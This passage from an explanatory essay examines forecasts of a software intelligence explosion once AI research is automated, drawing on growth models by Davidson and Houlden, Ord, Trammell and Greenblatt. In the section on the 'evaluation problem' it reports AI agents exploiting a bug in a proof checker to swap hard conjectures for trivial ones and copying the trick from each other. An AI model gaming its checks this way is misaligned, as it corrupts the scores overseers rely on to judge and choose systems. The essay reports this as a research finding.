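| 10 | about 1,000-fold | just under 48 | 51.5 |
| 20 | about a million-fold | just under 48 | 61.5 |
| 30 | about a billion-fold | just under 48 | 71.5 |

After the fifth doubling, the minimum takes effect and growth becomes exponential, with one doubling a month. That is 24 times the original pace and about 4,000-fold a year. So the minimum keeps growth finite but delays a million-fold improvement by only a little over a year. If a million-fold were the most software could improve, which is the low end of Davidson and Houlden's range, the delay would make little difference to the outcome.

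Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Some feedback loops in AI development take only seconds, such as a system rewriting an AI agent's scaffold (the code that gives a model its tools and instructions). Better methods for the main training run take months, and a successor to today's chipmaking technology could take decades. But the shortest loops affect only a small part of what makes AI good at research. An agent that kept redesigning its own scaffold without changing the underlying model would probably soon run out of improvements.

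If rounds stop getting shorter but each still improves A by the same proportion, Ord expects an explosion to go through several phases. Growth is exponential at first, at the speed of human research. As AI does more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again but much faster, at machine speed, then levels off as software approaches some ceiling.

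Ord also objects to the form of the growth equation, in which each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by the same factor, so any acceleration leads to infinity. If each doubling instead added the same amount to the growth rate, progress would accelerate forever without becoming infinite. This could happen if researchers benefited slightly from having more colleagues, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord considers this a narrow case, because diminishing returns could easily outweigh this benefit. But once he includes the generation time, acceleration without infinity becomes the normal case.

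None of this makes progress slow. If A grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continues, A never becomes infinite but still rises about 300-fold in the first year. Ord points out that progress doesn't have to accelerate to be dangerous. A constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-speed progress every year.

### Does every improvement need a new training run?

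Training a new leading model takes three months or more and is one of the longest waits in software research. Epoch AI found in 2025 that longer training accounted for about a third of the growth in training scale since 2018. It expected the longest runs to reach about nine months by around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029), and thought runs longer than that would make little economic sense.

Before the final training run, companies also run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release (Denain and Wu, 2026, *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*). Much of this work can overlap with the previous model's training, but some of it adds to the generation time.

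Software has recently doubled every 4.5 months by Chan and colleagues' measure, so ten times that pace means a doubling about every two weeks. The next table shows how much each round would have to improve software to sustain that faster pace.

| Generation time | Improvement needed per round |
|---|---|
| 9 months | about a million-fold |
| 3 months | about 100-fold |
| 1 month | 4.7-fold |
| 2 weeks | 2-fold |
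| 1 day | 5% |

Automated researchers might find a 100-fold improvement in three months, but they would have to do it without getting any better themselves, which slows the feedback loop. Suppose the automated workforce in the 17-month example improves only every three months, when a new model comes out that includes everything discovered so far. Software then takes about 27 months to improve 370-fold, instead of 17. The average pace between one model and the next doesn't reach ten times the recent pace until the fourth year. Even so, software improves nearly 300,000-fold in the first three years, compared with about 250-fold at the recent pace.

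This calculation is generous in one way, because a company can't easily add a new method to a run that is nearly finished. But it also assumes that runs always take three months, and a company could make them shorter. If training became 13 times as efficient, a company could train an equally capable model in a week. Ord says that Eth and Davidson considered AI systems that repeatedly speed up their own training like this, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last. They don't suggest that this could continue forever, and Ord expects training times to reach a minimum. A company also can't use the same efficiency gains both to shorten a run and to make the model more capable.

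Faster progress would give companies a reason to shorten their runs anyway. A run mostly uses the methods that were available when it began, so a long run produces a model with outdated software. Suppose the effective compute of a run is its length multiplied by the software level at the start. If software doubles every D months, the best length for a run is

D / ln(2) ≈ 1.4 · D

The best length for a training run is six and a half months when the doubling time is 4.5 months, and about 20 days when it is two weeks. The shorter run uses only a tenth of the computation, but a tenfold improvement in software makes up for that. On this simple calculation, runs get shorter in proportion to the doubling time, so retraining delays the acceleration without stopping it. Retraining would become a firm limit only when runs were too short to produce a useful model.

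A company can also keep improving a model it has already trained, which takes much less time than a new run. Three of the fivefold gains mentioned earlier within three months would exceed the 100-fold improvement in the table, if they multiplied and carried over to AI research. Chan and colleagues list improving existing models as a possible way around long training runs but say it's unclear how far it can go. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so it can probably achieve more than a new scaffold, but each round on the same model may well achieve less than the one before.

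Ord suggests requiring leading developers to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for the reinforcement learning that follows it. Companies must already know these figures. A rapid fall in either would be an early sign that the feedback loop was speeding up.

Developers or governments could also impose a minimum waiting time. Ord mentions monthly limits on capability gains, and pauses when a model reaches certain capability levels. If a company spent two weeks testing every new model before using it for research, each model would have to be at least twice as good as the last to sustain ten times the recent pace.

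### How many researchers can usefully work at once?

A larger workforce doesn't remove these waits, because some steps depend on the results of earlier ones. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models neglect this dependence. His alternative to the growth equation, mentioned earlier, includes it. In his example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes with today's tools, because they would have to find, build and test several rounds of improvements.

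A manufacturer with twice the workers, machines and materials can make at least twice as many goods by duplicating its existing production. Research teams gain almost nothing from duplicating work, so extra researchers help only if a company can divide the work into different useful tasks and combine the results.

Trammell identifies two obstacles in AI research. One is that training runs and experiments consist partly of calculations that have to wait for earlier ones. More chips allow more experiments at once, but they don't reduce the time each sequence of calculations takes. Faster chips would, but a software explosion has to happen without them. The other is coordination, since a million AI researchers would have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and choose promising directions.

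Even a company with a huge number of chips could not try every possible model at once. Even if each of a model's 10 trillion parameters could take only two values, there would be 2^(10 trillion) possible models. Trammell calculates that storing them all with today's technology would take a structure so large that light would need far longer than the age of the universe to cross it.

In his model, useful research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, research labour or "parallelization technology", his term for ways of dividing, coordinating and combining work. Anthropic's agent teams, which coordinate many AI agents on one project, are an example. If this technology improves at least as fast as research labour grows, the usual conclusions about an explosion still hold. If it improves more slowly than research labour grows, but faster than technology in general, an explosion still happens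 but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without causing further acceleration.

The growth equation gives a rough estimate of how large this effect could be. In the 17-month example, useful research labour doubles whenever A doubles. If the number of researchers who can usefully work at once rises only 1.8-fold each time A doubles, progress takes about 35 months to reach the tenfold pace. Below the 65% threshold worked out earlier, progress never reaches that pace.

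This weakens the evidence from historical estimates of r. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion on fixed chips, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one. Trammell thinks the means of working in parallel have usually kept up with the number of researchers. If so, we can learn little from historical data about what happens when those means fall behind.

AI researchers would probably be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and experiment records without years of training. Trammell accepts that this could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together, but says the increase would still be finite. He also lists benefits that don't depend on the number of researchers. AI researchers could become better at judging which research is worth doing, and presumably wouldn't leave to start competing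 companies.

Future AI teams could also be more diverse in their thinking than human teams, though for now copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He says that researchers have barely studied how quickly methods for working in parallel improve. One way to find out would be to give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up the training of NanoGPT, and measure their progress over a fixed period. The METR experiment described earlier used this problem, but a single curve of falling gains doesn't show whether the extra effort went into duplicate work or the easy improvements had run out.

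Past improvements could also help show whether discoveries have to come one after another. Different teams could have found them all at the same time if each works without the others, but researchers may have had to find them in order if some work only in combination. Gundlach and colleagues' results suggest that at least some are worth more in combination, because the losses from removing improvements one at a time multiply to more than the loss from removing them all together. That doesn't prove that anyone had to discover them in sequence.

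### The work that still needs people

Until AI can do every research task, the remaining human work limits the pace by Amdahl's law. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, gives the formula and applies it to scientific progress:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Here f is the share of the work that AI speeds up, and S is how many times faster that share becomes. If AI does 95% of AI research instantly and people do the other 5% at their old speed, the overall speed-up is 1/0.05, or 20. If AI does its share 20 times as fast instead of instantly, the overall speed-up is only about 10.

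A 20-fold speed-up would fit a year of software progress into less than three weeks, so an explosion is still possible if a little human work remains. But if the remaining share stayed at 5%, the fast pace wouldn't last, for the same reason it wouldn't last with limited computing power. If r is 1.39, software could improve at most about 64-fold before progress slowed to today's pace.

The limit may also be well above 20. In Tadepalli's model of efficiency and capability, it is

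maximum research effort = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

L is the number of human researchers and α is the share of tasks that AI can do. The elasticity σ now describes how easily more work on one task makes up for less work on another. For example, a company that can run thousands of experiments depends less on human judgement about which ones to run. If σ is close to zero and AI can't do 5% of the tasks, the limit is again 20, because all the researchers move to those tasks and each task gets 20 times as many people. If σ is 0.5, the limit is 400.

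The remainder should also shrink as AI improves. If it falls from 5% to 2.5%, the limit rises from 20 to 40 with σ close to zero, and from 400 to 1,600 with σ at 0.5. Tadepalli assumes that the human share falls as a power of the level of technology, so that 1 − α = A^(−μ). Putting this into the growth equation gives the condition for the pace to keep accelerating when only human work limits it:

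r · μ / (1 − σ) > 1

With r at 1.39 and σ close to zero, each doubling of A has to eliminate at least 39% of the remaining human work. With σ at 0.5, 22% is enough. Progress can therefore accelerate before AI can do everything, as long as AI keeps taking over tasks quickly enough.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, it finds that sufficiently fast automation of research could in principle cause an intelligence explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. This condition covers research on hardware as well as software, so the finding is weaker evidence for an explosion in software alone. When chips also improve, they add to the supply of AI researchers and less progress in software is needed, but a company with a fixed stock of chips has only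 the software gains.

Nobody knows which tasks would be the last to need people. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study, found that both optimists and sceptics distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants thought AI could easily produce many ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Another said research ideas have a "long tail", in which most are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable. If so, an AI system could judge ordinary ideas as well as a person and still miss the few that matter most.

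AI has already made some progress on both. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems can sometimes predict better than human experts which research ideas will succeed. One automated system came up with ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference. But workshops accept many modest results, so the paper's acceptance is only weak evidence that AI can find rare and valuable ideas.

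Benchmarks may not reveal the remaining gaps either. Ord notes that the task length METR measures could rise to infinity without AI matching human intelligence, because a model would only need to be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test. It could still lack creativity, or be unable to learn from a few examples or keep learning from experience. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) proposes linking AI benchmarks to the opportunities for faster progress in each field of research. For AI research, companies could usefully start by recording which steps in their projects still have to wait for a person, and for how long.

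## How far could software improve before it reaches a limit?

No software could make a pocket calculator think as well as a top scientist, so there must be a limit to how much software can improve on any given hardware. Davidson and Houlden call this limit the "effective limits" of software. They estimate that software will be 6 to 16 orders of magnitude away from it when AI first fully automates AI research, which means software could still become between a million and 10 quadrillion times more efficient.

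They reach this range by estimating how much more efficiently people learn than the first fully automated AI researcher will, and then how much the best possible software could improve on human learning.

### Learning as efficiently as a person

Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first AI system able to automate AI research will take 10^28 operations, while a person's lifetime of learning takes about 10^24. The person therefore learns with 10,000 times (four orders of magnitude) less computation. They call this a "very toy calculation" and widen the estimate to between two and six orders of magnitude.

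Both numbers are estimates. The first is for a system that doesn't exist yet, and if training it took only 10^27 operations, the gap would be three orders of magnitude. The second equals about 10^15 operations a second for 30 years, or roughly a billion seconds. But brains don't perform arithmetic operations the way chips do, so any figure depends on which details of a neuron's activity matter for thinking. A tenfold error in the second number would also change the gap by one order of magnitude.

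It also isn't obvious whether evolution counts as part of the brain's training. The figure of 10^24 leaves it out. This is fair if evolution corresponds to the research that goes into designing an AI system, because the figure of 10^28 operations leaves out that research too. It is less fair if evolution gave people knowledge that an AI system has to learn from data.

The size of the genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have built into the brain. Davidson and Houlden put the limit at about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes. The brain has about 10^14 synapses (connections between neurons), so the genome has at most one bit for every 100,000 of them. It can't specify each one, so most of the detail in an adult brain must come from growth and experience. But 125 megabytes is enough for an excellent learning method and some useful instincts. Evolution also had a very long time to find that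 method, and it adapted the brain's hardware to suit it. A company with a fixed stock of chips can't adapt its hardware. The brain shows that such efficient learning is physically possible, but today's chips may not be capable of it, and researchers may not be able to discover how to do it.

Culture is less of a problem for the comparison. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on how AI could develop beyond human level, attributes most of the recent growth in human abilities to accumulated knowledge and tools rather than genes. But language models learn from the same textbooks as human experts, so both benefit from knowledge that took centuries to accumulate.

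Breadth of knowledge is harder to account for. A person learns one or two specialities, while a language model learns something about nearly all of them, so part of the 10^28 operations may go towards wider knowledge. The efficiency gap in learning any one subject could then be smaller than four orders of magnitude.

Even if the gap is right, it measures how much less computation could produce the same ability, whereas an explosion depends on how much more ability the same computation could produce. Davidson and Houlden interpret their range in the second way. No one has seen what a brain-like learner would do with 10,000 lifetimes' worth of computation, so inferring the second quantity from the first requires a further assumption.

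### Learning better than a person

Davidson and Houlden then list seven ways in which software could improve on human learning.

| Possible improvement | Gain in efficiency | Basis for the number |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data relative to the size of the brain | 10–100,000-fold | Extrapolation from measurements of language models |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10-fold | Rough estimate of how people spend their time |
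| Better learning material | 3–300-fold | Guesswork |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3–100-fold | Guesswork |
| Combining the traits that make some people more able | 3–10-fold | Guesswork based on differences between people |
| A better learning algorithm than evolution found | 3–30-fold | Guesswork |
| Better communication between copies | 3–10-fold | Guesswork |

There are good reasons to expect some gain from each. For example, a synapse can adjust only to what happens near it, while the standard training method for neural networks updates the whole network at once. But none of these reasons is enough to calculate how large the gains would be.

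The low values multiply to about 7,000, or four orders of magnitude, and the high values to about 10^14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 orders was extremely high and suspected that they had counted some gains twice, so they lowered the upper estimate to 10. Adding the two to six orders from the previous step gives a total of 6 to 16 orders. The reduction from 14 to 10 is a judgement, and it is as large as the estimated gap between AI and human learning.

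The largest entry depends on the idea that the brain is "undertrained". DeepMind found with its Chinchilla language model that training on about 20 tokens per parameter made the best use of computing power. If a synapse counts as a parameter and a second of experience as a token, a 30-year-old's brain would need about two million times as much data to reach that ratio. Tamay Besiroglu calculated for Davidson and Houlden that a model with the right balance of data and parameters would match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

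This implication is hard to believe, because reducing 10^24 operations by 4.5 orders of magnitude leaves only about 3·10^19. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so with 20 tokens per parameter the model would have about 500 million parameters. That is a third of the size of GPT-2, a 2019 model that could barely write a coherent page. Davidson and Houlden accept that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and a second of experience is not much like a token. It is much more plausible that people would become more capable if they could keep learning for thousands of years, but that doesn't establish how much more capable.

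Little historical evidence supports such large gains. Davidson and Houlden cite a hundredfold improvement over three years in the efficiency of training a model as good as GPT-2, and they know of no example that is much larger. Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain a 22,000-fold improvement over 11 years, or 4.3 orders of magnitude, but much of it seems to have depended on growing computing power. Even the low end of the 6-to-16 range is more than anyone has observed in software of this kind, though the limit could still be that far away.

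### The acceleration would end before the limit

As software approaches its limit, improvements become harder to find. Davidson and Houlden model this by lowering r by the same amount with each doubling of A, so that it reaches zero at the limit. Progress stops accelerating when r falls below 1. If the limit is L orders of magnitude away and r starts at r₀, this happens after

L · (1 − 1/r₀)

orders of magnitude. With their central values, an r₀ of 1.2 and a limit 11 orders away, the acceleration ends after 1.8 orders, when software is about 70 times better. If r₀ is 1.89, Ho and Whitfill's central estimate for language models, it ends after 5.2 orders. Software keeps improving after that, and for a while it may still improve much faster than it does today, but the pace is falling.

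Davidson and Houlden say that this assumption could easily be very wrong in either direction. r might stay near its starting value until software is within a factor of ten of the limit, or it might collapse much earlier, for example if further gains require huge experiments that the company doesn't have enough chips to run.

The distance to the limit also affects their starting value of r. Their other evidence suggested about 1.7, but they lowered this to 1.2 because they expected software to advance three orders of magnitude by 2030 and assumed the limit was ten orders away. If the limit were only six orders away, the same calculation would give 0.85, and progress would never accelerate.

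### Lower ceilings

Ord criticises a tendency to assume that an explosion would continue until it reached the limits of intelligence itself. Even a mind at those limits would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game to an opponent with a large advantage, and might be unable to predict chaotic systems.

He lists several lower ceilings. One is the matter and energy available, since our solar system has only one of the galaxy's 200 billion stars. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, and the best possible neural network may be far below the best algorithm for the same chips. Training data may lack information about many subjects, especially knowledge that people can't easily put into words. Finally, the system that starts the explosion may have flaws that its successors inherit, or progress may stall as the software becomes too large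 or complex to improve.

With the chips held constant, the main limits on software progress are set by the algorithm, the data and the starting system. We can learn little about these limits by comparing AI with the brain, because the brain is not the kind of neural network that companies train today. If such networks can't learn as efficiently as people do, progress could stop after an order of magnitude or two and resume only when a human or an AI found a different approach. Davidson and Houlden don't model such an early stop.

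Ord adds that different explosions may therefore plateau at different levels. This matters for concentration, because a follower can catch up with a leader that has plateaued only if the follower's own plateau is at least as high.

Genewein and colleagues describe the highest limits. The speed of light limits how fast information can travel, erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, and no program can answer certain mathematical questions. But they stress that we can rarely use these limits to determine whether a particular achievement is possible. Perfect chess, for instance, would require searching far more positions than any computer could, yet programs that only approximate it play extremely well with a small fraction of the computation.

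One theoretical upper bound is AIXI, an imaginary agent that achieves the highest possible average score across every task a computer could represent, with simpler tasks counting for more. No computer could run AIXI. Programs can approximate it more closely with more computing power, but the simplest versions need enormous increases in computing power for steady gains. AIXI shows that there is a great deal of room above human intelligence, but not how many orders of magnitude software would have to improve to reach it.

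Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, at least if we count the abilities of large groups of AI systems that share what they learn. They also see some theoretical reasons to think that today's methods could reach superintelligence, but say these arguments are incomplete and inconclusive.

Alexander Lerchner has proposed a limit called the "abstraction barrier". A modern language model trained on the usual amount of text, but all of it from before Newton, seems very unlikely to work out general relativity, because it would lack the concepts that the theory builds on. Today's models may be able to combine human concepts but not form fundamentally new ones from raw observations. If a system has to test new concepts against the physical world, it can't progress faster than the experiments allow.

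The example is persuasive when applied to a model that only reads. But the barrier, like the shortage of real-world data, may limit what an intelligence explosion achieves in physics or biology more than it limits the explosion itself.

### What does an order of magnitude buy?

A million-fold improvement in software could make AI systems more numerous, faster and more able, but it doesn't make a system a million times more intelligent. In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that every tenfold gain in effective compute from better software could provide three times as many copies, each thinking 1.25 times as fast and about 1.2 standard deviations more able. A standard deviation measures how widely people differ, and the best person in a profession of two million is about five standard deviations above the median.

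The next table applies this to a gain of six orders of magnitude, using Greenblatt's rounded figures.

| | At full automation | After a million-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Copies running at once | 20,000 | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a person | 50 times | 200 times |
| Equivalent number of researchers at human speed | 1 million | 4 billion |
| Ability of each copy in AI research | About the tenth-best human | Over 6 standard deviations above the best human |

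The number of copies and their speed are fairly easy to understand, but the last row, the improvement over the best human, isn't. It would be somewhat larger than the gap between the median professional and the best one. Davidson and Houlden, who use Greenblatt's conversion, describe it as three times the gap between a median expert and a top expert. These comparisons are loose, since two accounts of the same estimate differ this much.

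Greenblatt bases the 1.2 mainly on differences between released models. GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams such as the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and he thinks it used 10 to 30 times as much effective compute. OpenAI's o1-preview, o1 and o3 each scored about one standard deviation higher than the one before in competitive programming and mathematics. Other comparisons give higher values. The relation between brain size and IQ suggests two to six standard deviations per order of magnitude, and the training of AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program, suggests two to four.

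He describes the error bars as huge. Exams and programming contests are also poor measures of research ability, because they consist of short problems with known answers. Six standard deviations above the best human is far outside the range of the data, so nobody knows whether the pattern continues.

Greenblatt also considers a more cautious version based on rank, in which each order of magnitude improves a system's position among human professionals 20-fold, for example from 200th to 10th. He thinks this may fit better around the level of the best humans but underestimates progress beyond it. Today's best Go programs, for instance, would probably beat the best player from a billion Earths.

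The growth equation for the feedback loop assumes that a tenfold improvement in software provides ten times as much research labour. In Greenblatt's conversion, copies and speed together provide only 3.75 times as much. If greater ability added nothing, q would be about 0.57. With Chan and colleagues' values of λ and β, progress needs a q of 0.72 to accelerate. To reach that, the gain in ability from each tenfold improvement would have to help as much as making the workforce at least 40% larger. That seems likely, since Greenblatt observes that the best researchers at AI companies achieve far more than the median ones. But he also warns that greater ability may stop helping much not far above the human range, at least in some fields. The acceleration could then fade even while software kept getting more efficient.

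### When the measure grows faster than the ability

Whether AI improves quickly or slowly can depend on the scale used to measure it. Ord uses the example of Elo ratings, which measure the strength of chess players. The ratings of chess programs have risen by roughly equal amounts each year, which looks like linear progress. But every 400 points multiplies the odds of beating a fixed opponent by ten, so those odds have grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and there is no agreed scale for intelligence that would let us choose between them.

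Some measures can even become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the average time a system works before it makes a mistake. Suppose a system goes from making one mistake in 100 tasks to one in a million. The average number of tasks between mistakes has grown 10,000-fold, while reliability has risen from 99% to 99.9999%. If the system stops making mistakes, that average becomes infinite, but reliability only reaches 100%. The system can do the same tasks as before, and it may be no better at harder ones.

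Ord thinks effective compute could behave similarly. Unlimited effective compute would solve many problems, but performance could level off in fields where a computer can't check the answers, however efficient the software became. A system with infinite effective compute might still be worse than people at some kinds of intellectual work.

Effective compute can also exaggerate progress. It measures how much more computing power the old methods would need to match the new ones, so a new method that does something the old ones could never do counts as an infinite gain, even if the new ability is modest. The range of 6 to 16 orders of magnitude therefore makes sense only for improvements that the old methods could have matched with more computing power.

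Even where a computer can check answers, the checking has to stay reliable as the systems improve. Genewein and colleagues call this the "evaluation problem" and consider it one of the most plausible practical barriers to self-improvement. They describe a study in which AI agents tried to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the automatic proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and other agents soon copied the trick. Their scores no longer reflected their ability, even though mathematics is one of the easiest subjects to check. A company that used such scores to choose its next system would tend to pick one that was good at exploiting flaws in the checker.

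Several agents in the study noticed the cheating and tried to report it, so AI systems may be able to help with checking. But once these systems can do things no person can, people will find it much harder to tell whether their reports are right.

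## How fast and how large do the forecasts say it would be?

The most explicit forecast of both speed and scale is Davidson and Houlden's simulation for Forethought. It starts when AI research is fully automated, keeps the stock of chips constant and needs four inputs. The first two, discussed earlier, are the distance to the limits of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at 6 to 16 years of total progress, and r, for which they use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 with a median of 1.2. (Their r already allows for the fixed supply of computing power.) The other two are the size of the first jump in speed and p, which measures how much faster research goes when more researchers work in parallel.

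### How large would the first jump be?

Davidson and Houlden assume that full automation makes software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as it was from 2020 to 2024, with a median of 8. The evidence consists of guesses, thought experiments and a formula, because nobody has observed a company with 900 times its usual research labour (30 times as many researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast).

Leibowich, Jurkovic and Davidson put this scenario to five AI researchers, who expected overall AI progress to become between 2 and 20 times as fast. The geometric mean, which is less affected by a single very high guess than an ordinary average, was 5. Software normally supplies only half of progress, so with constant chips it would have to improve ten times as fast to make overall progress five times as fast. When the same researchers estimated the gains from separate sources, such as fewer bugs and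 smaller experiments, their answers implied a factor of 14 overall, or 28 for software. Since changing the question nearly tripled the answer, the survey is weak evidence about the size of the speed-up.

A larger workforce would have to share the same chips, leaving less computing power for each researcher. Researchers questioned for *AI 2027*, a detailed 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, thought they would be 40% slower with a tenth of the computing power. If that pattern held down to one nine-hundredth of the computing power, each researcher would keep about 22% of their output, and 900 times as many researchers would together work about 200 times as fast. *AI 2027* adds other assumptions and estimates that research would be only 21 times as fast.

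The team also estimated specific gains, for example from better experiments and less wasted computing power. Its estimate was a factor of 5 for an AI system that matches the best human coders and 417 for one that matches the best researchers. Davidson and Houlden consider their own system closer to the coding system. Much of the disagreement about the jump may therefore come from different views on how good the first automated researchers would be.

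Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, a forecaster, imagine an AI company with a thirtieth of its researchers, each thinking at a thirtieth of normal speed. They argue that if you expect this company to progress far more slowly, you should perhaps expect a large gain from having thirty times as many researchers, each thinking thirty times as fast. The thought experiment doesn't provide an estimate of that gain. It also has the same weakness as Greenblatt's similar argument about computing power, because losing labour may slow progress much more than adding labour speeds it up.

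Finally, Davidson and Houlden use a formula in which labour accounts for half of research effort and computing power for the other half. Thinking 30 times as fast multiplies the pace of research by 30^0.5, or 5.5. Having 30 times as many researchers helps less because they get in each other's way, so it multiplies the pace by 30^(0.5 × 0.6), or 2.8. Together, the two changes multiply the pace by about 15. If labour's share is only a third, as Ho and Whitfill's spending estimate suggests, they multiply it by about 6. The formula also doesn't cap the speed-up from labour. The cap of four discussed earlier would keep the jump below 4.

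Davidson and Houlden chose a jump of 8, lower than most of these estimates, because less capable AI will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. That seems sensible, but 3 or 20 would be about as easy to defend.

Part of the jump may already have happened. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If the old pace was similar to that of 2020–2024, making three years of progress in one year would require only 1.5 times Anthropic's present pace, and making ten years of progress would require five times. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's progress still comes partly from growth in computing power, which the simulation leaves out.

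### One run, step by step

Davidson and Houlden use a median value of 0.3 for p, so doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 23% faster. They get 0.3 by multiplying a parallel-work exponent of 0.6 by labour's share of 0.5, though they know of no good evidence for that exponent. Their range for p is 0.15 to 0.6.

Software alone has recently doubled every three months by their measure. With a jump of 8, the first doubling after full automation takes 3/8 of a month, or about 11.4 days. Each later doubling follows from the one before:

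next doubling time = doubling time × 2^(p·(1/r − 1))

In the first step, p·(1/r − 1) is 0.3 × (1/1.2 − 1) = −0.05. The next doubling therefore takes 11 days, which is 2^(−0.05), or 96.6%, of the time the previous one took.

Software doubles four times a year at the old pace and supplies half of progress, so a year of total progress equals eight doublings. The median limit is 11 years away, or 88 doublings, so r, which falls steadily to zero at the limit, drops by 1.2/88 each time. (Eighty-eight doublings would normally be 26 orders of magnitude, not 11. Davidson and Houlden count a doubling of training efficiency as two doublings, because it makes AI systems more capable as well as cheaper, and they treat a tenfold yearly gain as roughly four doublings.)

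The table shows the results of repeating these steps.

| Total progress so far | Doublings | Months since full automation | r | Pace of software progress (2020–2024 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1.20 | 8.0 |
| 1 year | 8 | 2.7 | 1.09 | 10.0 |
| 2 years | 16 | 5.0 | 0.98 | 10.7 |
| 3 years | 24 | 7.3 | 0.87 | 9.5 |
| 4 years | 32 | 10.3 | 0.76 | 6.6 |
| 5 years | 40 | 15.1 | 0.65 | 3.4 |

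About 4.4 years of progress happen in the first year. Most of this speed comes from the first jump, since the feedback loop raises the pace only from 8 to a little under 11. Progress is already slowing after five months, and after about 21 months software is improving more slowly than hardware and software together did before the explosion. By then, about 5.6 years of progress have happened, roughly half of what was available.

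If only the jump changes, the first year brings 1.1 years of progress with a jump of 2 and 6.7 years with a jump of 32. The first figure is low because chips no longer contribute. If the jump stays at 8 and only the starting value of r changes, the first year brings 1.5 years of progress when r starts at 0.6 and about ten when it starts at 2.4.

### What the full simulation gives

With all four inputs drawn at random, 57% of simulation runs fit at least three years of total progress into one year, and 18% fit at least ten. In 41% of runs, at least three years of progress fit into four months, and in 12%, at least ten years do. So about two-thirds of the runs that fit ten years of progress into one year also fit ten years into just four months.

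Three years of progress in one year doesn't require much of a feedback loop. If software progress stayed eight times as fast for a year without accelerating further, it would produce four years of progress. The 57% figure is therefore mostly a judgement that the first jump will be fairly large and that progress won't slow down too soon afterwards. Ten years of progress in one year is much more demanding, because the limits have to be more than ten years of progress away and r has to stay favourable until software gets close to them.

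Thirty years of progress in one year would require either a new paradigm or limits much further away than Davidson and Houlden assume. They give no probability for such a paradigm. They also don't model the opposite possibility, that today's methods stop improving soon after full automation.

All these figures assume that nobody slows the process down with pauses for safety tests, legal checks or human researchers who want to understand the new systems. Growth in the number of chips would make it faster. Requiring training runs to get shorter as progress speeds up barely changes the results.

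### If automation arrives gradually

The main simulation starts with a sudden jump, although AI is already speeding up research. In another version, AI at first speeds up software progress by only 10%, and this speed-up grows over five years to the full factor of 2 to 32. Computing power doubles 12 times over those five years, a 4,096-fold increase, and then stops growing.

With a gradual start, the chance of at least ten years of progress in one year rises to 32%, even though AI would use up easy improvements along the way. The chance of at least three years hardly changes, at 59%.

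The increase comes mostly from different inputs. In the main version, Davidson and Houlden had lowered r and the distance to the limits to allow for progress before full automation. The gradual version simulates that progress directly, so they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance from 11 to 14 years. Davidson says that with the old inputs, the gradual version would produce a slower explosion. Reasonable people could choose either set of inputs, so the probability of ten years of progress in one year is uncertain by about a factor of two within this model.

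### A forecast based on research taste

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) divides the process into stages. It first estimates when AI will be able to do all of a company's coding, then how long AI will take to match the best human researchers in "research taste", which means choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the last stage, AI does all the research and may go on to become superintelligent. The group defines superintelligence as AI that beats the best humans by twice as much as they beat the median professional, at virtually all intellectual tasks.

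Davidson and Houlden count better AI as extra researchers, which the AI Futures Project considers unnatural. The project expects better research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments, to drive any software explosion, because a company with limited chips gains most from choosing better experiments and less and less from faster coding. Its central question is whether taste improves quickly enough to make up for ideas becoming harder to find.

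In the AI Futures Model's median case, if only research taste improved, each doubling of AI's contribution to the speed of research would take about 20% longer than the last. The doublings get faster in 38% of the model's simulations, whereas Davidson and Houlden give about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after the first jump. But the model also includes growth in computing power, so AI can reach superintelligence quickly even when better taste alone would not be enough.

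With Lifland's inputs, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence arrives within a year of automated coding and a 43% chance that it arrives within three years. Lifland's own estimates are 30% and 60%. They are higher partly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy, so his 60% reflects more than a software explosion.

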